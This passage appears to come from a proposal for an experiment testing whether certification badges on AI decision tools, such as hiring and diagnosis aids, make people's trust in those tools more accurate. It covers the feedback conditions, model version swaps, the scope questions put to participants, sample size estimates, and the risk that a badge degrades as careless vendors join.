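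The test should also vary feedback, with half of the participants learning the right answer after every CV and the others learning it only for applicants they accepted, as employers do. In the skin-lesion study, people never learned the correct diagnosis, which may be why their estimates did not become more accurate over 15 cases. If a mark's effect disappeared with full feedback but persisted with partial feedback, the certifier would know that the mark needs more care in jobs such as hiring.

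In a fifth session, the researchers could replace the accurate tool's model with a worse one. The badge would stay the same for some participants, and for others it would turn grey or show that the new version was awaiting assessment. This would test whether version information affects behaviour.

Participants should answer questions about the mark's scope only at the end, because earlier questions would draw their attention to it. They would choose from a list what the certifier had checked and say whether the mark applied to the new model. The list would include options such as data protection, accuracy and fairness, as well as "don't know". Comparing these answers with participants' decisions would show whether people who understand a mark's scope also rely on it correctly.

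The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted wrong verdicts from 30% to 35%, researchers need about 1,370 independent decisions on wrong verdicts in each group. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so if each person judges 20 wrong verdicts and those decisions have a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 330 people. The certifier should also announce beforehand what would count as success. A reasonable rule is that estimates must become more accurate and people must not accept more wrong verdicts, unless the tools are accurate enough that agreeing with them more readily improves decisions overall.

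Testing a mark this way would be cheaper than testing the oversight of every product, because hundreds of products can carry the same mark. But the certifier would need to keep checking which vendors hold it. If careless vendors joined later, as seems to have happened with TRUSTe, a mark that had made users' trust more accurate could start to make it less accurate, even if its design stayed the same.
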